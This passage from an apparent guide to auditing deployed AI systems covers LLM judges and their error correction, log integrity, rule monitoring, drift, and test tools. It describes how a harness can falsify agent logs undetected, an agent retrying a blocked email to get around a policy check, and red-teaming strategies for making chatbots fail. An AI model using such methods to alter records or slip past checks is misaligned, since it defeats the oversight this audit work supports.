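Preparing graders well can raise agreement between them. *Beyond Naturalness* (2026) had three linguists grade 50 samples of synthetic speech, discuss their disagreements and rewrite the guidelines before the main work. It treats three graders as the practical minimum for a stable measure of agreement. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) describes a larger operation for classifying research papers. Each of its 32 graders had to score at least 95% on a 100-item test. Two graders classified each paper, and a third settled disagreements.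 Kappa for the main classification was 0.87, calculated from the grades given before the third grader stepped in. This is the right time to measure agreement, because afterwards every case has one agreed answer.

More training won't make graders agree on some questions, such as whether a reply is rude. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that taking account of each person's grading habits raised the best number of graders per item from 9 to 20 in a collection of toxic comments, and from 40 to 100 in another dataset. Few companies will pay for that many graders, but the insurer can avoid some of this disagreement by writing a narrower criterion, such as whether the reply insults the customer.

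If disagreement between graders could change the verdict, the report should state this. Suppose the graders agree that the assistant missed nine of 400 complaints but disagree about another six. Since the assistant would pass with nine misses but fail with 15, the auditor should report both results and ask the insurer to clarify its definition of a complaint.

### When a language model grades the outputs

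People can grade a few hundred outputs, while an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another system's outputs, can grade all 20,000 conversations cheaply. It makes two kinds of mistake. Its *sensitivity* is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes, and its *specificity* is the share of unacceptable outputs that it fails. (Some researchers treat detecting a failure as the positive result and swap the two names, so it is worth checking.)

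Models used as judges are often much better at recognising good outputs than bad ones. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback on students' computer programs. The models usually accepted more than 96% of the good feedback (sensitivity) but typically caught less than 25% of the bad (specificity). Only about 7.5% of the feedback was bad, so a judge with rates of 96% and 25% would agree with human graders about 91% of the time while missing three-quarters of the failures. Newer models may well be better, but the tendency hasn't disappeared. *UDHRBench* (2026) tested four judges on human rights violations, and three missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable replies. One also refused to grade many of the bad cases. People should grade the cases a judge refuses, because dropping them makes the audited system look better than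 it is.

If the auditor knows the judge's error rates, she can correct its result. The judge passes some good outputs and some bad ones:

observed pass rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the *Rogan–Gladen* correction, which epidemiologists developed in 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

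Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.60, and passes 95% of the assistant's answers. The true rate of good answers is (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.99 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.55 / 0.59, or 93.2%. Of 1,000 answers, 932 are good, and the judge passes 923 of them. It also passes 27 of the 68 bad ones, for a total of 950. If the insurer requires 95%, the assistant just meets the criterion on the raw score but misses it on the corrected estimate.

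Asking several judges, or the same one repeatedly, helps less than the number of ratings suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine was equivalent to about two independent judges. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings by one judge on a test of answer checking were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. A majority vote of Jain and colleagues' 14 judges caught only 19% of bad feedback. Counting feedback as bad whenever at least four judges rejected it raised this only to 31%.

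### How many outputs people still have to grade

Nobody knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity in advance. The auditor has to estimate them from a *calibration sample*, outputs that both people and the judge have graded. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include the uncertainty of these estimates. Write p for the observed pass rate among n judged outputs, θ for the corrected rate, and S₁ and S₀ for sensitivity and specificity, estimated from m₁ good and m₀ bad outputs. The standard error of the corrected rate is then approximately:

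√[ p(1 − p)/n + θ² S₁(1 − S₁)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² S₀(1 − S₀)/m₀ ] / (S₁ + S₀ − 1)

With 1,000 judged answers and a calibration sample of 100 good and 100 bad ones, the standard error in the example is about 2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 89% to 97%. A version that Lee and colleagues recommend for small samples gives 89% to 99.6%. Both intervals include 95%, so the auditor can't tell whether the assistant meets the 95% requirement.

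The largest part of this uncertainty comes from the sensitivity, because most answers are good and even a small error in estimating it affects many of them. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the human grading, she would grade about three good answers for every bad one. Bad answers may be hard to find, since a random sample of 200 would contain only about 14. If she looks for them only among the answers the judge failed, the judge will appear to catch every failure. She could add known failures from past incidents if they are about as hard to recognise as new ones.

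The number of human grades needed depends on the judge and the precision required. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, getting an interval less than ten percentage points wide took about 200 human grades for a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a free program that corrects judge scores and requires at least 15 human grades to produce statistics. Fifteen is only the minimum for running the calculation, and is far too few to show a pass rate of 95%.

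Sometimes the auditor should use human grading alone. If people graded 200 randomly chosen answers without a judge, the interval in the example would be about 3.5 points either side, slightly narrower than with the judge. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot replies, and found none accurate enough for corrected scores to beat human grading alone, though one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. A judge can still help find suspicious conversations for people to read.

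Judge scores need a correction even when the judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations, comparing systems by raw judge scores produced too many differences that weren't real. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of finding a false difference was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". The risk was lower, but still present, with yes/no grades.

The correction fails when a judge's sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the judge then passes good and bad outputs equally often and the formula divides by zero. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a case like this in a company's food-ordering assistant. The automatic check failed none of 100 conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The judge had detected many problems, and its notes flagged suspected bugs in 125 of a set of 220 conversations. But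 its grading form covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it recorded nearly all the faults with orders and shopping carts under "brand voice". The check that could block a release didn't use these grades and failed a conversation only if the assistant crashed or broke a fixed rule. An auditor who relies on a vendor's judge should therefore plant a few obvious failures and check whether they show up in the final figures.

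### Why a correction may not carry over

Human grading is expensive, and measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every later version of a system reduces how much is needed. Lee and colleagues show that this works even if the new version has a different pass rate, provided that the judge's error rates on good outputs and on bad outputs are the same for both versions.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows what can happen when that condition fails. Two judges graded answers to biology questions by two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. The questions had an answer key, so the true result was known: Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. Here is what the judges' scores suggested, with one correction shared by both models:

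| Judge | True difference (Gemma minus Qwen) | Raw scores | Shared correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | +4.8 points | −12.7 | −33.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 points | −11.5 | −21.8 |

The correction made the error worse, and the true value fell well outside its confidence intervals. Both judges were much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones than they were with Qwen's. Fiedler measures this ability by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which for Mistral Large was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. The correction formula divides by this number, so a small value magnifies any mismatch. In mathematics, where the two values were closer, the shared correction still showed a clear difference between models that were almost equally accurate.

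Separate corrections for each model avoided the confident mistake, but the intervals were too wide to be useful. *Prediction-powered inference* did better. In its simplest form, it takes the pass rate people gave a sample, adds the judge's pass rate on all the outputs, and subtracts the judge's pass rate on that sample. If people pass 92% of 200 answers, and the judge passes 94% of those and 95% of all 1,000, the estimate is 92 + (95 − 94) = 93%. In biology, a refined version got the direction right but put the difference at about 14 points instead of 4.8. When a judge is this poor, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim instead of choosing the method that gives the most convenient answer.

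For the insurer, the judge's error rates measured in spring may be wrong after the vendor changes the model in June. Whenever the model or the judge changes, the auditor should have people grade a new sample of the model's answers and compare the judge's error rates with the old ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges and found that stronger ones were less biased, but even one of the best changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of the two answers was swapped. If the vendor upgrades both the assistant and the judge in the same week and the pass rate rises from 93% to 96%, the auditor can't tell from the scores alone which of the two improved.

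## Checking logs and monitoring a system in use

A test shows only how the assistant behaved during the test. For the rest of the year, the auditor depends on the *log*, the stored record of what the system received, did and returned. She also needs the log to find out why the assistant gave a particular answer, which she can't learn from a failure rate.

### What a log has to contain

Suppose a customer reports that on 3 March the assistant told her the insurer didn't cover her burst pipe, although her policy does. The auditor looks for eight things in the log of that conversation:

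| Field | What the log holds | What could have happened if this is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Input | "A pipe burst in my kitchen. Am I covered?" | The customer asked about something else |
| Instructions | Version 14 of the vendor's instructions | The vendor told the assistant to turn down doubtful claims |
| Model version | Full version name | The vendor had switched models |
| Retrieved documents | Policy conditions for 2024 | The assistant read the wrong document |
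| Tool calls | A search of the policy database, with the result | The search returned another customer's policy |
| Output | "Your policy does not cover this." | The customer misread the answer |
| Human action | An employee opened the conversation and changed nothing | Nobody looked at it |
| Time | The second at which each step happened | The customer changed her policy after the answer |

Here the retrieved document explains the mistake, because the customer's policy follows the 2025 conditions. If the insurer had stored only the question and the answer, the auditor would know that the answer was wrong but would have to guess why.

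Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, distinguish logging an action from logging enough detail to reconstruct it. They also prove that if a log omits a field a rule depends on, nobody can check the rule, however many events the log contains. For example, if the insurer doesn't record whether a person or a program sent each reply, a million stored conversations can't show that people answer complaints.

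*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that records should link technical events to the people who approved them, so that an auditor can see, for example, who approved version 14 of the instructions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says developers should build the logging and deployers should configure and protect it. It also calls for logs to include the model's reasoning. Auditors should treat that reasoning as a lead to check, since a model's stated reasons often differ from its actual ones.

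Standards for logging and monitoring are nearly ready. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes the final draft of an international standard for logging events in AI systems, and VDE describes a European draft that covers the events deployers need for monitoring. But Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, found that current guidance doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. The auditor should therefore list the log fields that each of her criteria requires, preferably before the insurer signs the contract.

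### Integrity and completeness

A log has *integrity* if nobody has changed its records, and it is *complete* if every relevant event has a record. A *hash chain* is the usual way to protect integrity. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a record, and any change to the record changes the hash. Each record includes the hash of the one before it, so if someone edits record 40, its hash no longer matches the copy in record 41.

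Someone who controls the whole log can alter a record undetected by recomputing every later hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026) therefore recommends regularly storing the latest hash outside the system. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) points out that a hash chain still verifies after losing its newest records, because the remaining links are intact. A chain also cannot reveal events that the software never recorded.

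*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines *harnesses*, programs that run an AI agent by passing messages between a language model and its tools. Harnesses usually write the agent's log too. The researchers made one harness falsify its log in 28 runs, leaving out the model's reply in 14 and inventing a sentence in the other 14. The log's hash chain still verified every time. Logs can also have gaps without deliberate falsification. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, omitted some of the model's tool calls from its log in 19 of 28 ordinary runs because it rejects certain replies and records neither the reply nor the rejection.

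Careful reading did not reliably reveal which logs had been altered. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 logs. The best of three language models flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

A second log that the harness couldn't write to worked much better. It recorded all traffic between the harness and the model, every process started and every file changed. The researchers compared the two logs in both directions. An item only in the second log was an omission, and an item only in the harness's log was an invention or a rewrite. With rules fixed in advance, this comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 unaltered logs. In an earlier trial, it found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs. The researchers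 then added exceptions that reduced the 37 to one. An auditor should expect to do similar tuning on a new system. The tasks were also short, at most seven minutes each. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that outsiders can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

The insurer already has a second record of handovers, because its own mail server logs every message that reaches the complaints mailbox. Suppose the assistant's log shows 368 handovers in a quarter and the mail server received 364. The totals differ by only four, but when the auditor matches the two records by conversation number, she finds 359 handovers in both, nine that were logged but never arrived, and five that arrived but aren't in the assistant's log. She still has to read a sample of conversations to find complaints that the assistant never recognised, because neither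 record would show them as handovers.

### What privacy takes away

A log that lets an auditor reconstruct every decision also contains details of customers' injuries, debts and family disputes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that this makes complete logs a valuable target for attackers. The EU's data protection law also requires organisations to keep only the personal data they need, and to keep it only as long as they need it. If the insurer deletes conversations after six months, an auditor who arrives in December can't read anything from the spring. An auditor should therefore have reviewers grade a sample every quarter, before the insurer deletes the conversations, and keep the grades.

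Some designs delete the content and keep proof of the event. The system in *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted content of old records but keeps their hashes and decisions, so an auditor can still verify the chain. *Mandato* (2026) describes storing a hash in place of a sensitive value. If the customer later produces the original letter, the auditor can check that it matches the hash. With these methods, an auditor can prove that the assistant handed over a conversation at 09:03 but can't tell from the stored record whether the customer was complaining.

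Outside auditors may not get the full log. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American standards institute NIST, cites legal limits on sharing personal data without consent and vendors' privacy promises to business customers. An auditor who receives a redacted log should list the missing fields and the criteria she could not check without them.

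### When every step looks acceptable

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching a database, sending an email and paying an invoice. Its mistake may lie in the sequence rather than in a single action. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent reads customer records and then sends an email that a person has approved. The log of these two actions shows nothing wrong, but a policy check had blocked the agent's first email, and the agent had tried again with different content. Without a record of the blocked attempt, an auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or got around the rule.

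If a person clicks "approve" in the agent's chat window, the agent's log may show the click without showing which recipient and attachment the person agreed to. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, an authorisation server stores the approval with the recipient and a hash of the attachment, and the mail gateway separately records what the agent sent. If the two records match, that email complied. If the approval log is complete but has no approval for an email the agent sent, that one case disproves the claim that a person approves every email. If the approval log for the hour the email was sent is lost, the verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor reports the lost log as a separate finding. The researchers invented the records to illustrate the method and haven't tested how well auditors apply it.

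Agents that work for a long time also *compact* their context, replacing earlier text with a summary to save space. The summary may leave out a rule the agent is supposed to follow. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes recording the active rules at each such step, so that an auditor can trace a forbidden action back to the summary that dropped the rule. In the paper's illustration, the records for a thousand steps take up about half a megabyte.

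### Writing a rule about the order of events

Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, check sequences with *linear temporal logic*, which engineers have long used to verify software and hardware. The insurer's rule might be that after a complaint, a person must reply before the case closes:

□(complaint → (¬closed U reply))

The box means "always", the arrow "implies", ¬ "not" and U "until". The whole formula means that whenever there is a complaint, the case must not close until a person has replied.

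Their method, TRAC, has two parts. A *labeller*, which can be a language model, reads each entry in the log and decides which of the named events happened. A program then updates what the rule still requires. Here is one customer's case:

| Time | Log entry | Label | What the rule now requires | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 09:00 | Customer asks about her claim | None | The original rule | Open |
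| Mon 09:02 | "I have written three times now and I am still waiting." | Complaint | No closing until a person replies, plus the original rule | Open |
| Mon 09:03 | Assistant apologises and hands over | None | Unchanged | Open |
| Tue 08:00 | Program sends an acknowledgement | None | Unchanged | Open |
| Wed 17:00 | Program closes the case | Closed | Impossible to meet | Violated |
| Thu 10:00 | Employee replies | Reply | Too late | Violated |

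No single log entry looks alarming, and an auditor who checked only whether the customer got a reply would have passed the case. The program also keeps the entries that changed the requirement, here the complaint and the closure, as evidence for the verdict.

The result depends on the labels. If the labeller had counted Tuesday's acknowledgement as a reply, the case would have passed. Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC's verdicts of "violated" and "satisfied" are always correct if the labels are perfect, but that guarantee doesn't cover a labeller that makes mistakes. The rule also sets no deadline. If the log had stopped on Tuesday, the verdict would have stayed open, and the verdict on a complaint that staff never answered or closed would stay open forever. The insurer can fix this by adding "two working days have passed" as an event that must not happen before the reply.

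An auditor can never mark an "always" rule "satisfied" based on a log that ends, because a later event could still break the rule. A log with no violations shows only that the rule has not been broken so far.

### Auditing, monitoring, predicting and intervening

An auditor can run TRAC over last year's logs, and a manager can run the same program live to be alerted as soon as a case closes too early. One version of TRAC restarts after each violation, so it can count them.

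Alamdari and colleagues tested log auditing on agents in three simulated settings, which were delivering packages by truck, cooking in a text game and doing a school science experiment. The agents had rules to follow, such as delivering one package before another, and sometimes broke them. TRAC with a language model as labeller found violations more reliably than language models that read the whole log and judged it. Even small models used as labellers beat the largest models used as judges. Giving the judges perfect labels did not reliably help them, which suggests that they had more trouble with the order of events than with recognising them.

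The six labellers were right 77–79% of the time in the truck setting, 87–99% in the cooking game and 98–99% in the science setting. The comparison somewhat favours TRAC, because the researchers used TRAC with perfect labels to determine the correct answers, so it could be marked wrong only because of labelling mistakes. The researchers also translated the rules into logic by hand for two of the three settings, and a company could make mistakes when doing this.

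A separate experiment used artificial logs to test whether language models could tell if one event came some time after another, with gaps of one to 1,000 steps. Smaller models began to fail at about ten steps and fell to near chance as the gap grew. The leading models coped with this simple rule but deteriorated on a more complex one. They also got worse when they had to check several complex rules at once, up to 20. The agent tests included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so today's models probably do better. The practical advice still seems sound, because a program that applies a fixed rule makes no mistakes about order and costs almost nothing to run.

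TRAC can also try to prevent violations. Before the agent acts, the monitor generates several possible continuations and counts how many would break a rule within the next three steps. If the share is too high, it can intervene in one of three ways:

- generate five candidate actions and choose the one with the fewest predicted violations
- add a reminder of what the rule still requires to the agent's input
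- take the next action from a copy of the model whose only instruction is to obey the rules

In 40 runs of each method in each setting, every combination of agent and setting had fewer violations with at least one of these interventions, without a significant loss in task performance. An insurer would have to find out which one works for its own agent. A simpler solution for the complaints rule is to have the software prevent a case from being closed while a reply is outstanding.

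### Continuous auditing

In *continuous auditing*, software automatically checks a system against set criteria in nearly real time and reports exceptions to an auditor. Accounting researchers introduced the idea in 1989. A 2022 paper was the first to state it explicitly for AI, and also reviewed 35 published frameworks and tools for auditing AI. The reviewers looked for six features, such as automation, real-time operation and regular repetition. Seven frameworks or tools had five or six of these features, ten had three or four, and 18 had at most two. Regular repetition was the rarest. The review relied on published descriptions, so even having most of the features doesn't show that a tool works.

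More tools have appeared since then, and Rao and colleagues describe a quickly growing market of commercial and open-source monitoring products. They drew on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants still lacked trusted standards and asked whether anyone had assessed the available products. One said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." TRAC and the second log from *Hearsay* automate two useful checks, but both come from research experiments.

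Management's monitoring and continuous auditing can use the same software, but different people control it. In monitoring, the insurer's head of customer service decides what to monitor, receives the alarms and fixes the problems. In continuous auditing, the auditor chooses the criteria, receives the results directly, reports them and leaves management to fix the problems. If the head of customer service can switch off a check that makes her team look bad, the check is monitoring, even if the insurer calls it auditing.

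### Drift

*Drift* is change in the conditions around a system, which can make it worse even if nobody alters it. It has three forms, which can occur together:

| What changes | Example for the ranking tool |
|---|---|
| The inputs | More applicants come from other industries |
| The outcomes | A smaller share of applicants would do well, because the job has become harder |
| The relation between inputs and outcomes | A well-written cover letter used to indicate a careful applicant, but now a chatbot may have written it |

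Changed inputs are the easiest to detect because the employer has them immediately. A common measure is the *population stability index* (PSI). The auditor sorts cases into groups, compares each group's share now with its share in an earlier period, and adds up:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose 50% of applicants used to have low scores, 30% medium and 20% high, and the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%:

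- Low: (0.40 − 0.50) × ln(0.40 / 0.50) = 0.022
- Medium: (0.30 − 0.30) × ln(0.30 / 0.30) = 0
- High: (0.30 − 0.20) × ln(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.041

The PSI is about 0.06 in total. By convention, a value below 0.1 counts as little change and one above 0.25 as a large change. These limits don't account for the number of cases. With 100 applicants in each period, chance alone would produce a PSI of about 0.04 on average, so 0.06 would be weak evidence of a real change. With 10,000 in each, a PSI of 0.06 would almost certainly reflect a real change.

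A low PSI doesn't show that the tool is still accurate, because the index compares only the share of applicants in each score group, not whether their scores were right. The shares could stay at exactly 50%, 30% and 20%, giving a PSI of zero, while the proportion of high-scoring applicants who do well in the job falls from 80% to 50%.

A small change in inputs can lower a system's performance if more of them come from a group that the system handles badly. The insurer's assistant hands over 40% of Polish complaints and 99% of the others. If the Polish share of complaints rises from 5% to 10%, the PSI is only 0.04, but the overall handover rate falls from 96% to 93%, which misses the 95% criterion even though the assistant hasn't changed. A high PSI can also be harmless, for example when more customers ask a question that the assistant answers well. In either case, the auditor needs graded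 outputs or real outcomes to know how accuracy was affected.

### Can monitoring replace periodic audits?

Marino and Lane argue that manual compliance checks can't keep up with AI systems, because a system may have changed by the time the checkers finish. A yearly audit of the insurer's assistant could miss a fault that appears in February and disappears in October. They propose an automated *Inspector* that diagnoses violations and a *Mechanic* that repairs them. However, the Inspector would need complete, current and verifiable information. Marino and Lane acknowledge that assembling it would be a large task and that verifying information from outside suppliers is still an unsolved problem.

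Too many alarms can make monitoring useless. Suppose 1% of the insurer's 20,000 conversations in a quarter break a rule, and the monitor catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the rest. It raises 180 correct alarms and 990 false ones, so only 15% of the alarms are real. Staff who find nothing wrong in most of the cases they open will start to skim them, and may then dismiss the real ones. If the insurer cuts the share of rule-abiding conversations that are flagged from 5% to 0.5%, about 65% of the alarms will be real. The auditor should check what staff did with a sample of alarms, because the number of alarms doesn't show whether anyone responded.

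For many failures, nobody knows the right answer when the monitor checks the system's output. For example, an employer never learns how well an applicant it didn't hire would have done the job. A complaint that the assistant didn't recognise is also hard to find, because it looks like an ordinary conversation in the log. If the monitor uses the same language model as the assistant, it will probably overlook the same complaints, and the dashboard will show no problems. People therefore still have to read a random sample of conversations that raised no alarm.

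Continuous auditing can also make the auditor part of the system she audits. Suppose she runs a weekly check for late replies. The complaints team finds her list useful, stops keeping its own and waits for hers each Monday. The list is now a control, and next year she would have to judge whether her own control works. If she also ran the Mechanic, she would be auditing her own repairs. To see how far this has gone, she can ask what would happen if she stopped the check for a month. If complaints would go unanswered, management should take over the check.

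The insurer would do best to have management monitor the assistant daily and the auditor check the monitoring from time to time. The auditor can run the rules on a separate copy of the logs and compare the violations she finds with management's alarms. With management's permission, she can also plant 20 test complaints that the assistant will miss, then count how many the monitor flags and how many of those would have led to a reply to the customer.

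## The tools available and what auditors still lack

Much of this work needs software. The insurer's auditor has to send hundreds of complaints to the assistant, store the replies, get them graded and match one log against another. Most of the programs she needs are free, but few work without an engineer's help on a system like the one she is auditing, and she has to decide for herself what to test.

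### What auditors had in 2023

The fullest count of audit tools is now history. The researchers behind *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* collected 390 tools between August 2022 and September 2023, so their list predates most tools for testing language models. They counted anything that auditors use, including checklists and statements of principle, and sorted it by stage of the audit:

| Stage | What the tools are for | Number |
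|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Finding systems and harms worth investigating | 43 |
| Standards | Choosing criteria and documenting how a system meets them | 184 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Using access that the system's operator provides | 12 |
| Data collection | Gathering evidence without the operator's help | 42 |
| Performance analysis | Measuring and explaining what a system does | 116 |
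| Communication | Presenting results to a wider audience | 2 |
| Advocacy | Pressing for change afterwards | 13 |

The numbers total more than 390 because some tools serve several stages. A summary table in the same paper gives slightly higher figures for six of the seven. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) puts the collection at 435 tools, presumably from a later version. Standards and performance analysis account for nearly three-quarters of the entries.

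The researchers also interviewed 35 practitioners from 24 organisations. Those who studied online platforms often used Selenium, a free program that automates a web browser and can imitate a user. The most popular performance tool on the code-sharing site GitHub was SHAP, which calculates Shapley values. An earlier survey of 152 practitioners found that 62% used ready-made tools such as IBM's AI Fairness 360, but only 7% followed a standard framework for the whole audit.

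Many practitioners built their own tools. One journalist almost always had to write custom scrapers (programs that collect data from web pages) and said they "break all the time". A government auditor found that existing tools would only complicate the work. Another auditor valued building their own infrastructure because colleagues who disliked an answer could not easily take the question to someone else.

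One of auditors' most frequent complaints was about access to data, which no tool can provide if the operator refuses. Once auditors had the data, they spent a long time making sense of it. One said that 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns meant, yet the researchers found no tool for cleaning or managing audit data. They also found no public registry of audit reports. Auditors wanted help choosing between tools, and they wanted someone to maintain them. One suggested giving tools an expiry date.

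The researchers drew their sample largely from their own networks in North America and Europe, and the tools were mostly English-language and publicly listed. The counts are therefore weak evidence of what large companies use internally.

### What has changed since

According to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), research since 2023 shows that companies now use and adapt fairness and explanation toolkits in their daily work, but still struggle to use them appropriately. Developers have also released many tools for language models, including agents that conduct part of an audit.

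In 2025, Verma and colleagues still considered the available tools and metrics inadequate, and noted that the law gives independent auditors too little protection from lawsuits. In 2026, Kim and colleagues found many tools for single tasks but few frameworks that cover a whole audit.

### Libraries for fairness and explanation

Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 are free libraries (collections of ready-made code) that calculate measures such as the impact ratio. They work from a table of decisions showing each person's group and, for error rates, the correct outcome, so they don't need access to the model. SHAP and LIME, which produce feature attributions, must query the model many times with altered inputs. All four require someone who can program in Python.

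The employer's auditor may not need any of these tools at first, since she can calculate an impact ratio in a spreadsheet. A library becomes worthwhile when she wants error rates for dozens of groups or attributions for thousands of applicants.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* also describes companies customising SHAP and LIME to highlight the features most relevant to a particular audience. This makes an explanation easier to read but could also remove the postcode the auditor most needs to see, so she should ask for the full list of features.

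### Frameworks for testing language models

A test framework sends a set of cases to a model, stores the replies and grades them. One of the best documented is Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, develops with the nonprofit Meridian Labs. UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* explains that a test has three parts:

- The **dataset** is a table of inputs, each with an ideal answer or guidance for grading.
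- The **solver** produces the reply, either by sending the input to a model once or by running an agent over many turns.
- The **scorer** grades the reply by comparing text, asking a language model or following a rule that the user writes.

For the insurer, the dataset could be a spreadsheet of 400 complaints, each marked "hand over". An engineer would write a solver that sends each complaint to the vendor's test account, and a scorer that checks whether the assistant requested a handover. The auditor could write the spreadsheet herself and read the results in Inspect's log viewer, which shows every conversation.

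Inspect also includes more than 200 ready-made evaluations, but these are mostly general benchmarks for coding, reasoning and knowledge, and wouldn't show whether the assistant recognises a Polish complaint. Auditors also need to check the default settings, because one built-in grader has the model under test grade its own answers unless the user names another model.

Inspect is free and its developers update it often. The package details for the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271*, released in September 2026, list researchers and developers as the intended users.

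*AuditKIT* (2026) lists many alternatives. Some, such as DeepEval, specialise in grading with LLM judges. Others, such as Promptfoo, Giskard and Microsoft's PyRIT, test for security weaknesses and harmful outputs. In its comparison of eleven tools, *AuditKIT* gives itself full marks for recording exactly what produced a result, Inspect and Promptfoo partial marks, and the other eight none. This comparison comes from the makers of a competing tool, so an auditor should check it. She can partly make up for a tool's incomplete records by writing down the version and settings of every tool she uses.

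### Agents that conduct the test

Inspect requires someone to write each test case, while Petri, a free tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025, uses a language model to invent the conversation. In May 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Anthropic had transferred Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. Anthropic says it did this to make Petri independent of any AI lab, so that others will see the results as neutral. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models tend to sabotage AI research.

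Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes how it works. The insurer's auditor could use it like this:

1. She writes a short *seed*, a paragraph describing the situation. For example, a customer whose claim was refused becomes frustrated, asks twice whether anyone will look at it again, and never uses the word "complaint".
2. A testing model invents the customer and talks to the system for up to 30 turns. It can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different message.
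3. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on each chosen behaviour, citing the messages that support each score.

Petri has more than 170 ready-made seeds and 38 behaviours to score, such as flattery. None of those described in the documentation concerns complaints handling, so she would have to add "fails to hand over a complaint" herself. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the judge also scores the test itself, flagging conversations in which the testing model got stuck in a loop or never carried out a valid scenario. She should remove those before looking for failures.

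Running Petri requires command-line skills and paid access to the models. A full run of the standard seeds typically takes a few hours and costs a significant amount, and model providers may block accounts that generate too many harmful requests. The documentation's example uses Claude models as both tester and judge. If the insurer's assistant also runs on Claude, the auditor could use another company's model for at least one of those roles to reduce the risk of shared blind spots.

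By default, the testing model also writes the target's instructions and simulates its tools, so the insurer would learn about the language model but not about the vendor's instructions or the forwarding software. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on called Dish that solves this for some products by running the target inside its real software, with its real instructions and tools. The documentation's example is a coding agent, so an engineer would probably have to build a similar connection for the insurer's assistant, with the vendor's permission.

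Repeated runs are also hard to compare. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* notes that the testing model generates new data and user replies each time, so a difference between two runs may come from the scenario. The auditor can instead use Petri to find failures, save the customer messages that caused them as fixed cases in Inspect, and send the same messages again after the vendor's repair.

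As with any search for failures, the share of Petri conversations that go wrong doesn't estimate how often real customers meet the problem.

### People auditing with AI help

An agent can also assist a human auditor without replacing her. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, tested this on a shopping chatbot. They call the arrangement Human-Agent Audit Collaboration and designed it over 15 meetings with three industry practitioners. It divides the work like this:

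| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Think of messages that might make the chatbot fail | An agent suggests three; the auditor uses, edits or ignores them |
| Read the reply and decide what to try next | The auditor |
| Identify failures | An agent flags them; the auditor confirms or rejects |
| Write the report | An agent drafts it; the auditor edits and submits it |
| Group the findings from many reports | An agent |
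| Decide which findings matter | The company's own AI specialists |

The agent that suggests messages draws on twelve strategies, such as claiming to be a professional or building a false claim about a product into a question. In one example, a shopper says her mother can't afford her medication and asks which supplements could replace it.

In February 2026, 71 students from one course at an American university each spent 12 minutes attacking the chatbot with AI help and 12 minutes without it. About half started with the AI help. Most had never tried to make an AI system fail before.

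| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 248 | 310 |
| Successful attacks | 11 | 51 |
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Strategies tried per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Messages whose results students rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
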